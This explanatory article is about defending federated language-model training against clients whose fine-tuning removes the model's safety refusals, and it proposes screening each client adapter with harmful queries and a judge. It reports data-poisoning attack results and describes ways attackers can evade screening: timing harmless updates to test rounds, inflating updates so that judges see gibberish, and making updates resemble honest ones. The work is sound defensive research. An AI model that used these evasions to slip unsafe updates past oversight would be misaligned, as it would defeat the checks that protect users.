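# Screening client models for harmful output before aggregation in federated learning

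## How clients train a shared language model, and how one of them can make it unsafe

In federated learning, each party, or client, keeps its private data, trains a copy of a shared model on it, and sends the result to a central server, which combines the clients' results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed messages that make good training data but are too private, and often too bulky, to copy to a data centre.

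Researchers have since applied the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *OpenFedLLM*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that good public text was running short, while private holders of medical, financial and other records had plenty of data that they could not publish. Holders that may have too little data to train on alone might have enough together.

A chatbot should refuse some requests, but a client that trained on harmful material can return a copy of the model that no longer refuses them. When the server mixes that copy into the shared model, every client receives the result. As a safeguard, the server could put a fixed list of harmful queries to each client's model before combining the models, and act on the answers. Published defences score the clients' weights, filter their data or repair the combined model afterwards, but no published study seems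 to have measured this screening step. The damage it is meant to prevent is fairly well documented.

### One round of training

Federated training proceeds in rounds. In each one the server works with a random selection of the clients, since McMahan and colleagues found that adding more clients brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point. A round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model, the global model, to the clients it has drawn.
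2. Each of those clients trains the model for a number of steps on its own data. The result is that client's local model.
3. Each client sends its local model back.
4. The server averages the local models, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

The usual averaging rule is FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging. Write w for the weights of the global model at the start of the round, wₖ for the weights of client k's local model, and nₖ for the number of training examples that client k holds. The new global model w′ is then

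w′ = Σₖ pₖ wₖ, with pₖ = nₖ / Σⱼ nⱼ

where both sums run over the clients drawn in that round. Because the shares pₖ add up to one, an equivalent form is

w′ = w + Σₖ pₖ (wₖ − w)

The difference wₖ − w is client k's update: what its training changed. Combining the updates of a round in this way is aggregation.

A client's influence therefore depends on how much data it has and on which other clients the server draws. If the server draws three clients with 500 examples each, each supplies a third of the new model. If one has 2,000 examples and the other two have 500 each, that client supplies two thirds. The server has to trust the nₖ each client reports, since it cannot count examples that never leave the client.

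Averaging the weights of neural networks does not, in general, produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it fitted the full training set better than either network alone. This is why every client in a round starts from the same w. It is also a reason to expect the average to retain something of each client's training, even if that training was unwanted.

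### Adapters

A language model has billions of weights, and sending all of them back and forth every round would take a lot of bandwidth, so clients usually train a small add-on instead. The standard technique, low-rank adaptation, comes from *LoRA* (2021). For a large weight matrix W₀, the client adds two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W₀ + BA. Training changes only B and A.

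A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than the full matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the technique cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (Noh and Baek, 2025), the server gives every client the frozen base model. After that, the server and clients exchange only the adapter (the trained B and A matrices) in each round, and the server averages adapters instead of whole models. If it averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, the product of the two averages is not exactly the average of the products, so the new global model only approximates the mean of what the clients trained.

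An adapter may be tiny, but it is quite large enough to change how a model responds to a harmful request.

### What safety training puts in, and what training can take out

Ye, Wang and colleagues divide the training of a modern chatbot into three stages. The model learns first from a huge body of text (pre-training), then from instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and finally from people's preferences between responses (value alignment). Safety training is the part of the later stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In their example of preference data, the instruction is a question about how to make a bomb, the preferred response is an apology and a refusal, and the dispreferred response is the start of an explanation. Training on this example makes the model more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the other.

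Nothing protects this behaviour from later training. In instruction tuning, the loss on one example is

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the instruction, yⱼ is the j-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the recorded response, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token after the instruction and the tokens before it. Training lowers L, and so it raises the probability of whatever response the data happen to contain. The formula has no term for whether that response is harmless. Pair a dangerous question with a refusal and the model learns to refuse. Pair it with a helpful answer and the model learns to help.

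A company that trains a model in one place can read its data first and remove the worst of it. A federated server can't, because the original design is meant to keep each client's dataset off the server. The client sends only numerical updates to the model, though these still carry traces of the data. McMahan and colleagues noted that for a very simple text model, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words a user typed. They expected such reconstruction to be harder for a deep network, though still possible. They also mentioned clients that send corrupted updates, but treated this as a practical issue beyond the scope of their work.

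### How a local model becomes unsafe

The simplest case is a malicious client. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) first showed that such a client can break the safety training of a federated language model. The attacker trains on harmful questions paired with harmful answers but otherwise follows the rules. Honest clients train on ordinary questions with ordinary answers, or on harmful questions with harmless answers. The attacker wants the global model to comply with harmful requests but otherwise behave normally, so that the attack is hard to notice in everyday use.

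Ye and colleagues also explain why the attack is hard to notice. In older attacks on image classifiers, a malicious client might train its copy to label cats as dogs, which conflicts with what the honest clients teach. Here, honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer questions directly and in detail, but on different sets of questions, so they change the model in much the same way. The standard defences, which compare clients' weights, did little to stop this attack.

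A careless client needs no bad intentions and no harmful data. According to *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on strictly harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, and the mechanism is still poorly understood. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with the same finding. In some of them innocuous, general-purpose data partly removed the model's safeguards, and examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats seemed to do the most harm. So a client might download a respectable dataset, train on it, never check whether the model still refuses anything, and return a worse model than it received. The same review gives a sense of how little deliberately harmful data is needed: in one experiment 340 examples were enough to strip the safeguards from GPT-4. (The clients in most of the federated experiments below hold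 500 examples each.)

Ordinary private data, which federated learning exists to use, can also make the model unsafe, because people's messages and chat logs contain abuse, threats and bad advice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, call this "unintended data poisoning". Their examples are a developer debugging vulnerable code and a user discussing a sensitive political subject, and they also list unfiltered web pages and stored chat logs as sources. Noh and Baek give a milder example, in which someone asks whether it is a good time to buy a certain company's stock and the recorded answer warmly recommends it without mentioning risk. A client that trains on many such exchanges teaches the model to answer that way, even though nobody involved intends an attack.

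How a server should respond depends on how the harm is spread across clients. Malicious clients are few, and their local models should behave differently from the rest, even if their weights look similar. Harmful exchanges in private data may be present in some amount at nearly every client, so removing the affected clients is impractical when there may be no clean ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue for cleaning individual examples on the client's device.

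### Measured damage from malicious clients

The conference version of the attack paper (Ye, Chai and colleagues, ICLR 2025) uses an experimental set-up that later work has adopted. There are ten clients with 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the server picks three clients at random, and each trains for ten steps. Honest clients hold real conversations between people and chatbots from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections. Malicious clients hold harmful question-and-answer pairs, for instance from BeaverTails, a public dataset with human safety labels. After training, the researchers test the global model on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and compute the safe-response rate, which is the share of requests that get an answer judged safe. One of their judges is MD-Judge, a language model that classifies question-and-answer pairs.

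When three of ten clients were malicious, the rate measured by MD-Judge fell from 66.15% to 25.96% on Llama 2-7B, with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the harmful data. The model's score for general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 4.19 to 4.14. The effect persisted in a larger federation with the same proportion of malicious clients. With 30 malicious clients out of 100 and machine-written harmful pairs, the rate fell from 54.62% to 9.42%.

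One malicious client in ten is enough to make the shared model much less safe. Ye and colleagues tested this with WildChat data and a simpler judge that matches phrases. The safe-response rate fell from 79.04% without an attack to 54.81% with one attacker and 36.15% with two. Adding more attackers made little further difference.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, again with ten clients, three per round and 100 rounds. The table shows the percentage of responses that MD-Judge judged safe when the harmful data came from BeaverTails.

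| Model and honest clients' data | No malicious clients | 2 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | 75.77 | 20.77 | 14.81 | 7.31 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, WildChat | 53.85 | 10.58 | 7.88 | 6.54 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | 96.15 | 66.92 | 44.23 | 39.81 | 24.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat | 95.00 | 51.92 | 37.69 | 23.46 | 14.04 |

In the first row, safety falls by 55 percentage points with two malicious clients and by only six more with a third. Yet two clients in ten, with equal amounts of data, supply on average just a fifth of what goes into the global model. If the server draws three of the ten clients each round, 47% of rounds will include neither malicious client, another 47% will include one, and fewer than 7% will include both. Safety therefore falls sharply even though honest clients are the majority in over 90% of rounds. FedAvg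 averages the clients' weights in proportion to their data, but the effect on the model's behaviour is evidently not proportional. A likely explanation is that ordinary chat data contain few refusals, so honest training does little to restore the refusals that the attackers remove, though neither group tested this.

How much an attack lowers the safe-response rate depends on the model. When two of ten clients were malicious, the rate was 66.92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 20.77% for Llama 3.1-8B on the same data. The rate also depends on the honest clients' data. With no attacker, Llama reached 75.77% when its clients held LMSYS-Chat and 53.85% when they held WildChat. Any test that sorts clients by safe-response rate will have to allow for gaps of about 22 points between groups of honest clients.

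These figures compare two federated runs, one with attackers and one without, rather than a model before and after training. Ye and colleagues started from a pre-trained Llama 2 that had been through neither of the later stages, so the attack mostly prevented the model from becoming safe. Experiments that start with a finished chatbot are better evidence that safety training can be undone, and those experiments study the accidental case.

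### Measured damage from ordinary data

Noh and Baek started with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model. They divided 20,000 examples evenly among 20 clients, with harmful responses making up about 30% of each client's data, and ran 50 rounds with five clients in each. The model's AdvBench score fell from 99.6 to 72.5, or to 72.7 with a second averaging method, SCAFFOLD.

This fall can't be compared directly with the larger ones in the table, because it was measured differently. Noh and Baek's test counts an answer as harmless if it contains set phrases typical of refusals. Phrase matching can make a badly damaged model look passable. For the Llama model with two malicious clients in ten, Tao and colleagues report a score of 60.77% by phrase matching but 20.77% by MD-Judge.

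The cause of the fall is also uncertain. The model's helpfulness fell in the same run from 6.8 to 2.7 on a ten-point scale, so the training seems to have damaged the model generally. Noh and Baek do not report the obvious control, a run trained on the 14,000 acceptable responses alone. In the closest run they report, a filter removed about 74% of the harmful examples before training, and the AdvBench score recovered to 81.2, which reversed about a third of the drop. The remaining harmful examples may account for the rest, or fine-tuning on this dataset might have weakened the model's refusals even without them, as fine-tuning does for the careless client.

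Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small finished chatbot, across ten clients, two per round, on data that was 40% harmful. The share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. General knowledge was affected much less. The model scored 57.9% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0% after training on harmless data alone. Cleaning the mixed data brought the share of harmful answers to 14.0%, and training on harmless data alone gave a comparable level of safety, so the harmful content caused most of the damage in this experiment.

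The harmful content may not have been realistic. Zhu and colleagues made part of it by swapping the labels in an existing preference dataset, so that the model learned to prefer the worse response. Real client data, such as an argument in someone's email, doesn't come with such labels. The experimenters also chose the proportions, 30% in one study and 40% in the other, rather than measuring them on real phones or in company archives. Both experiments show that clients with no ill will can weaken a model's safety training if they hold enough harmful material, but neither establishes how much real clients hold.

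## The screening step, from received update to decision

Screening takes place between the third and fourth steps of a round, after the clients have sent back their local models and before the server averages them. Besides the base model, the server needs a query set, a judge and a pass mark. The query set consists of m harmful queries, q₁, …, qₘ. The judge is a function J, with J(q, a) = 1 if a is a safe answer to query q and 0 otherwise. The pass mark τ is a number between 0 and 1. As before, w is the global model that the server sent out, wₖ is client k's local model, and pₖ is client k's share in the average.

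1. The server loads the frozen base model and adds client k's adapter.
2. It puts each query qᵢ to the resulting model and records the answer, aₖᵢ.
3. It runs the judge on every answer, which gives m values J(qᵢ, aₖᵢ), each 0 or 1.
4. It computes the client's safe-response rate, sₖ = (1/m) Σᵢ J(qᵢ, aₖᵢ).
5. It accepts the client if sₖ ≥ τ and fails it otherwise.
6. Once it has repeated steps 1 to 5 for every client in the round, it combines the accepted updates by FedAvg into the new global model, w′. It computes the shares pₖ over C alone, the set of accepted clients.

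*IndexGuard* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) gives each weight matrix after an adapter is loaded as W₀ + (α/r)BₖAₖ, where r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling constant that the simpler formula W₀ + BA omits. If the server uses the wrong α, it tests a different model from the one the client trained.

Step 6 doesn't work if every client fails, because C is then empty. Tao and colleagues handle a similar problem in their own defence by having the server skip the round and keep the old global model when the clients' average safety score is too low.

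### One round with three invented clients

In this made-up example, a server tests models on 200 harmful queries and sets a pass mark of 85% safe answers. The global model it sends out answers 190 of the queries (95%) safely. Three clients train it: a clinic, a software firm and a company that runs an online forum.

| Client | Examples | Safe answers out of 200 | sₖ | Share of new model without screening | Share with screening |
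|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 500 | 188 | 94% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Software firm | 1,500 | 178 | 89% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Forum company | 2,000 | 84 | 42% | 50% | 0% |

The forum company fails the screening, so the server leaves out its update, which would have supplied half of the new model. The other two clients' shares double. The software firm now supplies three quarters of the model, although its local model is the less safe of the two that passed. A pass-or-fail rule gives a client that barely passes the same weight per example as one that passes easily.

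If the server had instead allowed a drop of at most five percentage points from the model it sent out, the firm's model would have failed too, because it dropped by six. The clinic's model, which dropped by one, would have been the only one left, so it would have become the new global model.

### Earlier servers that tested what clients sent

The idea of testing a contribution on trusted data before using it is older than chatbots. Security researchers had a rule called Reject on Negative Impact, which removes a training example if including it makes the trained model noticeably worse. In federated learning, the server has no access to the examples, but it can apply the same kind of test to the updates.

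Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, did this for distributed training in which each worker sends a gradient, the direction of a single training step. The server scores a gradient u by

score = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the current model, γ is the step size, f is the average loss on a small trusted sample, and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how much the loss on the sample would drop if the server took the step. The last term penalises large steps, since a small bad step does less harm. The server ranks the gradients by score, discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring ones and averages the rest. The experiments used 20 workers, an image classifier and a trusted sample of only four images at a time. Unlike most earlier defences, the method tolerates a majority of faulty workers, because it scores each gradient on the server's own data rather than by comparison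 with the other gradients.

In Fang and colleagues' *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the server builds two global models for each client, one with that client's local model and one without it, and compares them on a small trusted dataset. One version of the test compares error rates and the other compares losses. The server then removes the c clients whose local models increase the error rate or loss the most, where c is an assumed upper limit on the number of malicious clients.

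The results were mixed in tests on recognising handwritten digits, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 trusted examples. One aggregation rule tested was trimmed mean, which averages the values of each weight after dropping the most extreme ones. An attack designed for that rule raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Rejection by loss brought it back to 12%, but rejection by error rate lowered it only to 21%. Under Krum, a rule that keeps the single local model closest to its neighbours, the attack raised the error rate from 14% to 72%, and rejection by loss lowered it only to 58%. In a few cases the defence increased the error rate, which Fang and colleagues attributed to removing honest clients.

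Loss often did better than error rate, probably because an error rate on 100 examples moves in steps of one percentage point, whereas the loss reflects small changes in the model's confidence. This matters for screening because the safe-response rate is also based on a count. A local model that has become much more inclined to comply, but still just about refuses, gets the same sₖ as one that has not changed at all.

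*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) tests the combined model instead. It aims to detect backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen, such as cars in front of a striped background. After each round, the server sends the new combined model and a history of recently accepted ones to a random group of clients. Each client uses its own data to measure how the error rate for every class has changed, compares the change with those in earlier rounds, and votes on whether to accept the model. If enough clients vote against it, the server discards the round.

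In the main tests on the CIFAR-10 image set, ten clients validating with their own varied data and a history of about 20 models caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds. When the server validated alone, using a trusted dataset of 1% to 10% of the data, it also caught every attack but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds.

*FLTrust* (Cao et al., 2020) compares the directions of updates and never looks at a local model's output, although it is often grouped with these methods. The server trains its own update g₀ on a clean "root dataset" of perhaps 100 examples. It then gives client k's update gₖ the trust score max(0, cos(gₖ, g₀)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. An update that points away from the server's gets no weight. The server rescales the others to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

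A more recent method in this line, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does test each local model. The server builds a synthetic dataset from the sequence of early global models and measures every local model's loss on it. In one version, the server treats a client as honest if its loss is below the median for the round. About half of the clients fail this test every round, even if all are honest.

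Zeno and the leave-one-out rules likewise remove a fixed number of clients. This works poorly when the server draws clients at random, because the number of malicious clients varies between rounds. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server draws three per round, a round contains no malicious clients 29% of the time, one 53% of the time, two 18% of the time, and three less than 1% of the time. A server that always removed one client would remove the right number in about half of the rounds. A fixed pass mark avoids this problem because the server can accept any number of clients, from none to all, but someone has to choose the mark.

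### What changes when the output is text

The trusted examples in those older methods come with correct answers, so the server can show a model a picture of a seven and check whether the output is seven. A harmful query has many acceptable answers, such as a refusal, a warning, or a helpline number, so the server has to let the model write out its answer and then have a judge read it. If the model picks its words partly at random, the same adapter can get a different sₖ on a second run. The server can prevent this by always taking the most probable next token, or reduce it by asking each query several times.

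The server also has to change what it expects of an honest client. In Zeno, the trusted sample and the workers' data come from the same distribution, so an honest gradient should usually lower the loss on the sample. Andreina and colleagues similarly expect the global model to improve a little each round. But there is no reason to expect that training a chatbot on a clinic's notes will make it better at refusing to explain how to build a bomb. At best, refusals stay as they were, and harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens them. Honest clients may therefore weaken refusals slightly, so the test has to distinguish small declines from large ones.

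The safe-response rate also doesn't measure usefulness. A network with scrambled weights does badly on any accuracy test, but a chatbot that refuses every request has a safe-response rate of 100%. One that produces gibberish may score nearly as high, depending on the judge, because gibberish contains no usable harmful information. To keep the shared model useful, the server also has to test client models on some ordinary questions.

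In one respect the task is easier. The validating clients in BaFFLe had no pictures of cars in front of stripes, since only the attacker knew the trigger, and they had to rely on side effects elsewhere. A client that has lost its refusals in general will show it on almost any list of harmful requests, and such lists are public. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor substitute for asking directly. Dogani and colleagues ran a federation of ten clients in which two poisoned 5% of their data with a backdoor. The backdoor came to work nearly every time, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed largely stable. (A plain list of harmful queries might have missed that attack too, because the queries would not contain the trigger.)

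### A minimum rate or a permitted fall

The algorithm above compares sₖ with a fixed minimum. The alternative in the invented example uses the drop dₖ = s₀ − sₖ, where s₀ is the safe-response rate of the global model the client received. It accepts the client if dₖ is at most a limit δ.

A fixed minimum refusal rate can reject a client because of a weakness in the global model it received. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the global model has slipped to 80%. A client whose training raises the rate to 83% fails, although it has made the model safer. If every client falls short in this way, the server rejects every update and training stops. The same happens from the first round if the federation starts with a base model that has had no safety training, as in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. Limiting how far a client's rate may fall below the global model's avoids both problems and also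 allows for base models that differ in how often they refuse.

This rule can miss a slow decline. With δ set at five points, the global model could lose two points per round for 20 rounds and end up 40 points less safe without any client failing. Comparing with several recent models, as BaFFLe does, would not help much because they would all have declined together. The server could instead measure the fall from a fixed reference, such as the model at the start of training or the safest global model so far, but this would bring back some of the inheritance problem. Using both rules is probably the sensible compromise. The server would use a limit on the fall in one round to identify clients, and a minimum rate for the global model to decide when to stop and repair it. These conclusions are inferred from how the rules work, as no experiment with language models seems to have compared them.

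### Every round or at intervals

Testing client models only every fifth round would save four fifths of the work but leave the other four rounds unprotected. Andreina and colleagues used as their benchmark an attack in which a single malicious client can plant a backdoor in one round. A malicious client that knows the schedule can also submit harmless updates in the tested rounds, so the server should choose those rounds at random and keep them secret.

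Random client selection widens the gaps between tests of any one client. Suppose a federation has ten clients, selects three per round and runs for 100 rounds. A server that tests every tenth round tests ten times. A given client is present for three of these tests on average, and has about a 3% chance (0.7 to the tenth power) of never being tested.

Some evidence suggests that repeated testing also improves accuracy. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) trained image classifiers with 15 clients under secure aggregation, where the server sees only the summed updates of overlapping groups of clients and has to work out which clients are malicious. They report F1 scores, which fall with missed attackers and false alarms and equal 1 when there are neither. With five attackers and evenly distributed data, one of their methods scored 0.58 in the best single round and 0.96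 when the server added up the evidence from all 20 rounds. On skin-lesion images the improvement was smaller, from 0.44 to 0.61.

The gain may not carry over to a server that tests clients one by one. Xhemrishi and colleagues changed the groups between rounds and found that repeating the same groups brought no improvement. By analogy, giving a client the same queries again may add little, while new queries would add more.

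### Before or after averaging

In the algorithm, the server tests each local model with the client's full update, but users receive an averaged model in which that update is only one part. The server could instead test w + pₖ(wₖ − w), where the update is scaled by its weight in the average. It could also adapt the leave-one-out rule and compare the safe-response rates of two global models, one built with client k and one without.

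Dilution gives a more realistic estimate of the harm, so it should lead to fewer false exclusions. A local model that fails badly on its own might have no visible effect as one part in 50. But a test on the average can easily be too weak to detect any malicious client. With 100 equal clients in a round, removing one changes the average by about 1%, and with 200 queries a single changed answer moves the rate by half a percentage point. Malicious clients also mask one another in a leave-one-out test, because if there are two, removing either leaves the other in place and the new model may be nearly as unsafe as before. Testing each update at full strength makes that client's effect easiest to see and prevents other updates from masking it.

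Testing an update at full strength can fail if the client has multiplied it by a large factor so that it still has an effect after averaging, as Cao and colleagues describe for backdoors. The inflated update may make the model produce nonsense, which a judge that looks only for harmful content may mark as safe. Averaging then shrinks the update back to the size the attacker intended. In this case, it would be better to test the model with the update scaled down as averaging would, or to reject updates of abnormal size.

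Testing every local model does not test the global one. Averaging the B and A matrices separately only approximates the mean of what the clients trained. The server can average the products instead, but Dogani and colleagues point out that it then has to compress the result back to a fixed rank, which is also an approximation. Either way, w′ is a new model whose answers the server has not yet checked. Running the query set once more, on w′, before sending it out would catch damage that no single client's model showed. If the server screens by measuring falls in the rate, this run adds little work, because the server needs the rate for w′ as s₀ in the next round anyway.

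### What has been measured

No known study tests exactly this procedure, in which each client's language model is given harmful queries before aggregation. The closest is *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which participants exchange adapters directly, without a central server. Each participant measures the refusal rate of an adapter it has received on a pool of probe prompts, using a probe trigger, and converts the result into a score. The participants that received the same adapter then pool their scores and vote on it, somewhat as in BaFFLe. A refusal test can therefore serve as an entry check on an adapter, although this one looks for backdoors rather than a general loss of refusals.

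Other recent defences examine the weights. Tao and colleagues train a classifier to recognise malicious adapter updates, and *Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends that approach to federations whose tasks change over time. Both groups test how well their defence worked by sending harmful requests to the global model, not the client models, and counting the safe answers. *FedGraph* (2026) links clients in a graph according to how similar their updates are. Ye and colleagues repair the global model after aggregation instead of screening clients.

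The screening step combines parts that have each worked elsewhere. Loading an adapter is routine, and researchers regularly score whole models on lists of harmful requests. The evidence for the final part, aggregating the remaining updates, is indirect. Ma and colleagues reduced the weight of suspicious updates when three of ten clients were malicious. After four successive tasks, the global model's safe-response rate averaged 95.98%, compared with 52.62% under plain FedAvg. Excluding malicious clients' updates therefore seems to protect the shared model, provided the server can identify those clients by some method.

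Whether sₖ identifies the right clients is untested. Researchers measured large falls in safety after 100 rounds of training, but in the standard set-up a client trains for only ten steps per round, starting from the global model it receives. Nobody seems to have published how far a malicious client's safe-response rate falls in those ten steps, or how much an honest client's rate moves. If the malicious client's rate falls 40 points and the honest client's moves two, almost any pass mark will work, but if the malicious client's falls only four, the attacker can pass in most rounds and do its damage gradually. The classifier of Tao and colleagues can pick out malicious updates from individual local steps, so the weights change recognisably within a round, but the answers may not change enough for a judge to notice.

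## The harmful queries and the judge that scores the answers

A safe-response rate depends on both the list of queries and the judge. The same local model can pass with one combination and fail with another, even at the same pass mark.

### AdvBench

Ye et al., Tao et al., Noh and Baek, and Zhu et al. measured safety on AdvBench, a set of 520 short, blunt English instructions to do plainly harmful things, such as write malware or explain how to make a bomb. AdvBench is therefore a reasonable way to detect a crude attack.

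AdvBench is a poorer test of subtler harms. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that one practitioner found many of the prompts differed only superficially, and that another had the same complaint about BeaverTails. Near-copies tend to get the same answer, so 520 such prompts test a model less thoroughly than 520 different ones would. AdvBench also has no category labels, no other languages and no harmless questions for comparison. It has no questions like Noh and Baek's about buying a company's stock, where the question is innocent and only the answer can do harm, so a client that teaches the model to give reckless financial advice might still get a perfect score.

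### Newer query sets

Several other lists sort their prompts by type of harm, which lets the server see where a model has become unsafe.

| Query set | Year | Harmful prompts | Types of harm | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | not labelled | none |
| BeaverTails, evaluation part | 2023 | 700 | 14 | none |
| HarmBench, test part | 2024 | 400 | labelled by subject and kind of task | none |
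| XSTest | 2024 | 200 | chosen to contrast with the controls | 250 |
| SORRY-Bench | 2025 | 440 | 44 | none |
| ReliableBench | 2026 | 41 | a selection from HarmBench | none |

A screening test with more categories can be worse at detecting a client model that has become unsafe in only one of them. Suppose a client's training removes every refusal in one category and changes nothing else. On the BeaverTails set, which has an average of 50 prompts per category, the overall safe-response rate falls by about seven percentage points. On SORRY-Bench, which has ten per category, it falls by just over two, so a server that permits a fall of five would accept the client. The server could compute a separate rate for each category, but the pass mark would then have to allow for the large sampling error in a rate based on only ten answers.

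Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, combined prompts from SORRY-Bench, BeaverTails and XSTest into a set of 1,840. They found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety could change with the benchmark. They also ran into disagreement over what counts as a harmful query. To pick out clearly malicious BeaverTails prompts, they had GPT-4o label each one innocuous, dual-use or harmful, then checked 100 by hand and agreed with 78% of the labels. A dual-use query makes a poor screening question because an honest client can reasonably answer it.

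*AILuminate* (2025) is a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It treats padding a prompt set with small variations on the same prompts as a threat to coverage, and the remedies it lists include getting prompts from several vendors and from writers with different backgrounds. ReliableBench, from an audit of automated judges called *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), instead shrinks the set to the 41 prompts on which judges were most accurate. That raised their average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. The score becomes more trustworthy, but the dropped prompts are the ones where harm is hardest to recognise, and some of those may matter to whoever runs the server.

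### The clients' languages and fields

If clients train in Korean or Arabic, the server should ask some of its questions in those languages, since a model that still refuses in English may not refuse in another language. Translating an American list isn't quite enough, because what counts as unsafe varies by country. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gives the example of a request about alcohol, which counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and fine elsewhere.

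The same goes for professional fields. A federation of clinics needs queries about dangerous doses, and a federation of banks needs queries that invite unsuitable investment advice. Judges seem weakest on this kind of material. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Giving the judge a custom policy may not help much. *Safety is Contextual* tested 13 judges and found that they broadly applied their built-in standard of safety regardless of the instructions. For specialist queries, the server may need people from the field to read at least some of the answers.

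### Harmless control questions

To catch a model that refuses everything, the server also needs questions that a good model should answer. The most useful ones are harmless but look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" XSTest has 250 questions of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

The server can also compute the share of harmless control questions that the model answers. A local model that refuses all 200 harmful queries and 150 of the 250 control questions has a safe-response rate of 100%, higher than any model in the invented round above, but it answers only 40% of the control questions.

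The two rates need different judges because one measures how often answers to harmful queries contain anything harmful, and the other measures how often the model refuses control questions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore uses Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, for harmful queries and phrase matching for controls. In a check on fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, Llama Guard usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did. The base model was an exception, with 3.2% by Llama Guard and 0.4% by phrase matching, probably because a model without instruction tuning doesn't refuse in stock phrases.

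### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest judge, which both Ye et al. and Tao et al. call Rule, checks only the answer. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a typical version, which converts the answer to lower case and counts it as a refusal if it contains any of ten fixed strings, such as "i'm sorry", "i cannot" or "advise against". This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

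Rule checks wording, not content, so it makes mistakes in both directions. It counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with "I can't stress enough how important ventilation is" and then explains how to make a poison gas. It misses refusals in French and replies that only give a helpline number. It can also miss "I'm sorry" when the answer uses a curly apostrophe and Rule's phrase list uses straight ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, criticises such checks for measuring format and uses them only as a secondary diagnostic.

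*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with Llama Guard 3 on 91,090 answers to harmful queries from experiments on harmful fine-tuning. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, about 11%. In 92% of these disagreements, Llama Guard rated the answer safe even though it contained no refusal phrase, so a screening rule based on phrase matching would have counted it against the client.

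### A safety classifier

MD-Judge takes the harmful query and the answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. It can therefore catch an answer that apologises and then complies, and accept a tactful reply that contains no stock phrase. Its mistakes are harder to predict than Rule's, which follow from a list of strings. Tao and colleagues report no human labels for the answers it scored, so their results don't show how often it was wrong.

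A judge's verdicts can depend heavily on which version of a request it is given. *SoK* describes a test of HarmBench's judge on answers saved from an attack that disguises harmful requests. The share of answers labelled harmful changed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether the judge was given the original request or the disguised one. A server can avoid this problem by asking plain questions. If it rewords its queries, perhaps to keep clients from recognising them, it has to choose which version to give the judge and use that version for every client.

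### A reward model

A reward model takes the same pair but returns a number. Its developers train it on answers that people have ranked, so a higher number means people would probably prefer the answer. The server can average these numbers over the query set, or use a cut-off to label each answer safe or unsafe. Unlike the safe-response rate, the average can fall before any answer changes from safe to unsafe.

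However, the scores have no natural zero, so a cut-off that suits one base model may be useless for another. In the WildChat experiments of Tao and colleagues, the average score without malicious clients was −1.80 for Llama 3.1-8B and −0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B. With two malicious clients in ten, Qwen's average fell to −1.96, only slightly below Llama's average without any.

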